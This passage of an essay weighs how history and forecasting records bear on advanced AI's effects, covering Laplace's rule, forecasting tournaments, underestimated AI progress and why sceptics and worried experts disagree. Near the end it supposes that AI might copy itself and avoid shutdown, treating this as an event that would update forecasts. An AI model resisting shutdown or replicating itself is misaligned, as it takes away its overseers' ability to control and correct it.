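| A more capable species | One newcomer, many victims | Fast once the gap is wide | Extinction for some of the weaker, success for others |
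| Failed prophecies | Hundreds | Slower than the prophet says | Neither paradise nor doom |

Forecasters can assign probabilities to several historical comparisons at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey on how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture and 11% with the rise of humans, leaving about 30% for lower ranks. They therefore thought, on average, that AI was as likely to match or exceed agriculture as to match electricity. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave nearly the same figures.

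### What twenty cases out of twenty would show

Suppose historians chose 20 transformative technologies fairly and found serious side effects in all of them. Laplace's rule would then give the 95% mentioned earlier for the next one. To see why, let *p* be the unknown chance that such a technology has serious side effects, and treat every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance of finding them *n* times out of *n* is *pⁿ*, so that is the weight each value deserves afterwards. The weighted average of *p* is then

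∫*pⁿ⁺¹* d*p* / ∫*pⁿ* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For 20 cases, this is 21/22.

One exception wouldn't change the result much. With *s* harmful cases out of *n*, the rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so 19 out of 20 still gives 91%. Of the six technologies compared earlier, only smallpox vaccination did little harm relative to its benefits, which would give 6/8, or 75%. That figure isn't very reliable, because most of the six were chosen for being famous.

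Even if every past case was harmful, that wouldn't show that every future case will be. As with draws from Bostrom's urn, a long run of harmful cases is much less certain than a harmful next case. After 20 harmful cases out of 20, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21/41 chance, about 51%, that the next 20 will all be harmful.

Someone who is only 70% sure that advanced AI belongs with the other 20 technologies, and would otherwise call it a coin toss, should put the chance of unforeseen side effects at 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 82%. Only a very strong belief that AI is different in a way that makes it harmless would lower that figure enough for planning for a strict utopia to make sense.

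But the count gives every serious side effect the same weight. A history in which each technology does ten units of good and one of harm would score 20 out of 20, and so would a history in which each does ten of good and eleven of harm, although people would grow steadily better off in the first and worse off in the second. The 95% is therefore evidence that there will be serious side effects, but not of how big they will be or whether the gains will outweigh them.

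We would learn slightly more by ranking the harms. If AI were a random draw from the same group as the other 20, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (just under 5%) of being the most harmful. But the ranking still couldn't show whether AI would be slightly worse than the previous worst or a thousand times worse. That difference matters to anyone deciding how careful to be, because most of the expected damage could come from that 5% chance.

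### How forecasters have done

If history doesn't settle which comparison is right, the next best test may be whose forecasts have come true. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers, out of 172. One was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

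One such miss doesn't discredit a forecaster, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but forecasters also underestimated AI on three other tests. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent, but faster progress in language models raised all the scores together, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps closer to what a single question would provide.

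The forecasters were too hopeful about clean energy, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.6 million. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the average individual in either group did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

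Assuming no change and extending a trend are both outside views. Both did well partly because many forecasting questions were about rare disasters that didn't occur or quantities that changed slowly. For AI, they produce conflicting forecasts because the trend has been steep. People who cite history to predict slow progress are usually relying on the history of other technologies rather than the recent history of AI.

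The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the short-term questions and how much risk they saw by 2100. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander noticed that forecasters agreed where the past data were clear, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. An outside view is least helpful for such unprecedented events.

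In a more recent and harsher assessment, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who writes about AI and had been more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

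The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026, an OpenAI model produced a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, and two months later Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. These results are consistent with the panel's forecast, but hardly anyone had expected them so soon.

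Forecasts of AI progress over a single year can be fairly accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on most of the other tests, though they missed by 20 percentage points on one that measures hacking. It may be easier to forecast one year ahead than three. People on every side also tend to be overconfident. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half could contain it.

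The most impressive forecast took an inside view. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it has "held up surprisingly well". One success is limited evidence of skill, because we hear about the scenario that worked and not the others. If 100 people each wrote one, and each had a 2% chance of being about right by luck, there would be an 87% chance of at least one hit. But Kokotajlo was later lead author of *AI 2027*, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Luck is a much less likely explanation for two good forecasts from the same person.

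Todd and the tournament scored forecasts of test results, revenue and similar measures, so none of these forecasters earned their record by predicting side effects. Nobody has scored forecasts of whether AI would leave people healthier, lonelier or better off, and a person could predict every benchmark correctly and still be wrong about all of that. The economy comes closest to an exception. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

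The Forecasting Research Institute asked about welfare in its 2026 survey. About 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Yet 68% of experts also expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships. This combination of an expected overall gain and a serious, foreseen side effect is close to Kevin Kelly's position, but the forecasts can't be checked until the 2040s.

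The same survey asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Since 2025, superforecasters have moved faster than experts towards expecting a large impact, which suggests they have learned from their earlier forecasting errors.

### Why the two sides stay apart

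In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI just because they haven't listened to each other. It published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The experts came through the effective altruism community and the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, so they weren't a random sample. For eight weeks, the participants read, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median worried expert spent 31.

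AI sceptics and people worried about AI hardly changed their forecasts after discussing the risk with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the discussion. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

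Both the sceptics and the worried group expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The median worried expert expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe damage within the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or wellbeing.

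The institute traced much of the remaining gap to different starting points. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from what humans did to less intelligent species. So each had chosen a reference class before looking at the details. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of the summary suggested that they had to, because anyone who expects a break with precedent has to explain it, while a sceptic can just point to the precedent. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable. Both points seem right, and together they explain why 80 hours of discussion achieved so little.

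### Is this really a dispute about the philosophy of history?

Fisher and Severini think history is a reliable guide to advanced AI. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to remake society, and sceptics, and split each camp into strong and weak forms. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom call it likely. Weak sceptics such as Modis also make long-range forecasts but fit a different curve. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years out.

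Fisher and Severini argue that the camps give different answers to three questions: whether a machine can be intelligent, how long a stretch of history a forecaster should use, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. They describe three possible worlds for the last question. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, stays steady if the two keep pace, and leads to a singularity if innovations grow faster. They say that the answers are "not liable to scientific proof".

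They are right that no amount of data can determine whether a forecaster should compare AI with electricity or with farming. They also make a good case against treating expert surveys as neutral evidence. Bostrom supported his forecasts with a survey he had helped to run. Only 31% of the people asked replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised.

Evidence can still be useful for claims that are "not liable to proof". We may never settle whether a machine can be intelligent in some deep sense, but the question matters less and less to the forecast, since a machine that proves famous conjectures will affect mathematics whatever we call it. METR found that one company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence about innovations and bottlenecks, though only for that company and a short period. The philosophical part of the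 dispute is mostly about what happens beyond the range of the measurements.

Believing that advanced AI is inevitable can also make it more likely to arrive, because governments and companies that believe this might race to build it first. Marx's forecast about workers had the opposite effect, helping to prevent what it predicted. Gilman (2026), in *The Epistemic Crisis Behind the AI Crazy*, adds that society has no agreed standard for what would justify a claim about the future. That would explain why people make opposite forecasts from the same test scores.

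### Williams's default scepticism

Williams, a philosopher, accepts that AI has made recent progress but is sceptical of a "superintelligence perspective" he describes. On this view, AI will do most of the work of improving AI within a few years, superintelligence will follow quickly, and it will transform the world very soon after. One of his reasons, much the same as Thorstad's, is that crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in history needs extraordinary evidence.

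This is sensible, but forecasters who agree that crazy things rarely happen can still disagree about how much evidence is extraordinary, depending on how they read history. Hanson counts two changes of economic era in about two million years. A forecaster who counts in years would put the chance of another in the next decade at 1 in 100,000. The economy also doubled about 26 times over that period, which is one change for every 13 doublings. A decade is now about two-thirds of a doubling, so a forecaster who counts in doublings would put the chance at 5%. To reach even odds, the first forecaster needs evidence that is about 100,000 times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't, while the second needs evidence that is only 19 times as likely.

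Williams doesn't think any of the sceptical arguments is decisive. He says the strongest show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, and that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than they expect. They don't show that believers are wrong about the direction of change. Since 2024, the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every three to four months, and a sceptic who expects this growth to slow still expects AI to become much more capable.

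This concession helps Newitz's case. If Williams is right about speed, earlier general-purpose technologies are a fair comparison, and they suggest that advanced AI will have serious side effects. Even if he is wrong, the reasons for expecting faster change are not reasons to expect it to be harmless.

### What would change their minds

Economic growth would be the clearest test of Hanson's comparison. World output currently doubles in about 15 years, or a little under 5% growth a year. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, if the next change came as gradually as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal. Several years of growth above 10% would therefore be hard to explain for people who compare AI with electricity. If AI did most mental work by 2045 and growth was still below 5%, people who believe in an economic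 explosion would have the same problem. Today's lack of large economic effects isn't evidence for either view, because both sides expected it.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants which events by 2030 would most change their extinction forecasts. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A clear demonstration would worry the sceptics, who were unmoved by theory, and several more years of progress without one would reassure those more worried about extinction. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. For both groups, one of the more informative signs was whether their own colleagues changed their minds.

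It is harder to say what evidence should change Newitz's mind. An AI that cured cancer wouldn't be enough, since penicillin was also marvellous and still had side effects. But the side-effects argument would be much weaker if AI were widely used for twenty years and caused no serious new harm that lasted long. An optimist like Amodei should reconsider if serious harms pile up faster than people fix them, even if AI keeps producing cures. For either test to work, both sides would have to agree in advance which harms count as serious and how to measure them.
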